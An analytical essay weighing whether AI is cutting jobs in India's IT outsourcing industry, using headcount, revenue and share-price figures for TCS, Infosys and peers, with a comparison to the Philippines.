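The outsourcers' record on productivity made him doubt that they could find good uses for spare staff. He measured productivity by value added per employee, which is the value of a firm's output minus the inputs it buys, divided by its number of staff. At India's five largest outsourcers, it rose from $34,000 in 2015 to roughly $40,000 a decade later, or about 1.6% a year. The rise would be steeper in rupees, the currency in which the firms pay most of their staff, because the rupee weakened over the decade. By his calculation, profit per worker hardly changed in dollar terms, so the gains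 went to employees, though not to beginners, whose salaries stagnated. He blamed the slow productivity growth on the firms' reluctance to back their workers with more capital.

A month earlier, he had made a similar complaint about Indian business in general. In *India's 12-Hour Workday Is The Wrong Kind Of Capitalism*, Mukherjee (2025) criticised new labour laws that allow a working week of four 12-hour shifts. He mentions AI only at the beginning and end of the column, and makes no forecast about its effect on employment. While other countries worry that AI will reduce the demand for human effort, he writes, Indian bosses are calling for working weeks of 70 or even 90 hours. He thinks they want longer hours to make up for their failure to invest in technology.

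In his January column, Mukherjee predicted that "most other programmers will become obsolete" as some talented engineers become many times more productive with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. If 20 programmers out of 100 become five times as productive, they can do all the work that the 100 did, and clients must order 80% more work to keep the other 80 busy. Mukherjee doubted that they would, because large orders for business software were "drying up". He also wrote that it was debatable whether clients were getting outsized gains from AI at all. The two positions are compatible if clients demand lower prices before the savings arrive, which seems to be happening. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), describes clients pressing the big Indian firms for lower prices and shorter contracts.

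### AI and the other causes

Besides AI, Mukherjee blamed heavy hiring during the pandemic, American visa fees, the trade war and India's new labour codes. These factors affect different parts of the accounts.

The pandemic probably explains much of the early slowdown. Companies had rushed to put their business online, and the $37 billion forecast for TCS dates from the end of that boom, so part of the gap would very likely exist without AI. According to Mukherjee, the industry was already shrinking in June 2024, for the first time in more than 25 years. Few clients were using AI seriously by then. Even at the end of 2025, the investment bank UBS put the share of organisations making meaningful use of it below 15%, according to Slashdot's *Indian IT Was Supposed To Die From AI* (2025), which summarises an India Dispatch article.

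The labour codes forced employers to set aside more money for gratuities and other benefits. That helps explain the 14% fall in TCS's quarterly profit, but it does not affect sales. The visa fee of $100,000 for each new entrant makes it more expensive to station engineers with American clients. This cuts into margins and may encourage firms to do more of the work in India.

The trade war is a more plausible reason for weak orders, since nervous clients put off spending. But software exports to the United States grew by about 11% in the year to March 2026, to $119.7 billion, according to Indian central bank figures reported by Huxiu. American demand held up well overall, even if some vendors lost orders.

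The best sign of AI's effect is that sales have grown faster than staff. In NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*, Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, cites figures from the industry association Nasscom showing that the sector's revenue rose by about 6% in the year to March 2026, while headcount rose by only 2.3%. Visa fees and tariffs don't explain why companies needed fewer people for each dollar of sales. AI could explain it, but so could companies giving work to staff who had been idle since the pandemic hiring spree, and it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

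### Job losses so far

TCS lost 19,755 employees, or 3.2% of its staff, in the quarter to September 2025, including people who left by choice. Bloomberg Law's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) calls this the company's steepest cut ever and names both AI and strained relations with America as causes. That quarter accounts for most of the net loss of 23,460 employees over the full year, according to Bhattacharjee's figures. TCS ended March 2026 with 584,519 employees, slightly more than the 582,000 it had when Mukherjee asked whether it needed that many.

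The decline then resumed. TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro together lost a net 9,100 people between April and June 2026, whereas a year earlier they were still growing. That is a real change of direction, but 9,100 is less than 2% of the workforce of TCS alone, which is far from most programmers becoming obsolete. TCS attributed its decision to let about 12,200 managers go to a skills mismatch and not to AI, though it has good reason to say so because politicians court it with free land.

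Investors have been more alarmed. On 4 February 2026, a few weeks after Infosys's shares jumped, India's index of IT shares fell by nearly 6%. Rest of World, a technology news site, linked the fall to Anthropic's release of tools that automate contract reviews, compliance tracking and sales forecasts. By mid-September the index was down about 21% for the year. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a firm's profits can fall without any loss of jobs in the country.

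Outsourcers can lose work without India losing programming jobs, though Mukherjee tends to treat the two as one problem. Many multinationals now run their own technology offices in India, which employ 2.36 million people by Huxiu's count. If a bank drops its contract with TCS and hires the same engineers for its own office in Bengaluru, TCS shrinks but India has as many programmers as before. This helps explain how the country's software exports could grow by 8.2%, to $221.4 billion, in a year when its largest outsourcer was cutting staff. Bhattacharjee reports that these offices are still hiring, but jobs there are not secure either. The payments company Visa made cuts in India in July 2026 as part of a worldwide reduction of about 2,600 jobs. The World Bank also found slower hiring among multinationals' affiliates in April, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened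 by AI boom*.

Young people looking for a first job are having the hardest time. In October 2025 the World Bank found that, after ChatGPT's release, job listings had fallen by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement. The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that the industry is coping but many graduates are struggling. Bhattacharjee describes recruits at Infosys, Cognizant and Accenture whose starting dates keep being postponed, so they are never counted in layoffs. Bardhan cites a Stanford study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 16% relative to older colleagues, but adds that researchers dispute the evidence and that some think the weakness began before ChatGPT.

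### The case that outsourcing will adapt

The outsourcers say AI brings them work. Before a large company can use AI widely, somebody has to clean up its data, move its systems to the cloud and connect them. In late 2025, analysts' checks with the industry suggested that this could take two to three years, according to Slashdot's summary. By then, Infosys thought the extra work from AI outweighed the fall in prices, the reverse of its view in 2024. It had also won a 15-year, $1.6 billion contract with Britain's National Health Service.

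Mukherjee's January column came a few weeks later. The higher sales forecast from Infosys fits the company's account better than his. But the companies have good reason to be optimistic in public, and $1.6 billion over 15 years is only about $107 million a year. If the preparatory work lasts two to three years from late 2025, it will also be largely finished by the end of 2028, and AI agents can already do some of it.

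The Philippines is a useful comparison because its outsourcing industry depends heavily on call centres, which many people expected AI to replace first. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that the industry ended 2025 with about $40 billion in export revenue and 1.9 million workers, and expected to reach $42.3 billion and 1.96 million by the end of 2026. As in India, revenue is growing faster than staff. The industry has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, a range that starts below today's level. Its trade association blamed the cut on AI, changes in what clients buy and stronger competition from abroad.

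Human workers may stay competitive on price for some time. The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost now. Bardhan cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling as much as tenfold a year, which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's prediction. Gartner could still be right if companies insist on the most expensive models, or if a few suppliers dominate the market and raise their prices, as Bardhan fears.

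The Indian firms are also changing how they charge. About 80% of TCS's contracts for business services now tie payment to results, according to Huxiu. A vendor that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI shortens a job. If it instead charges a fixed $1 million for the finished system and AI halves the labour needed, it keeps the saving until competitors or the client force the price down. That gives the outsourcers a way to survive, but also a stronger reason to employ fewer programmers.
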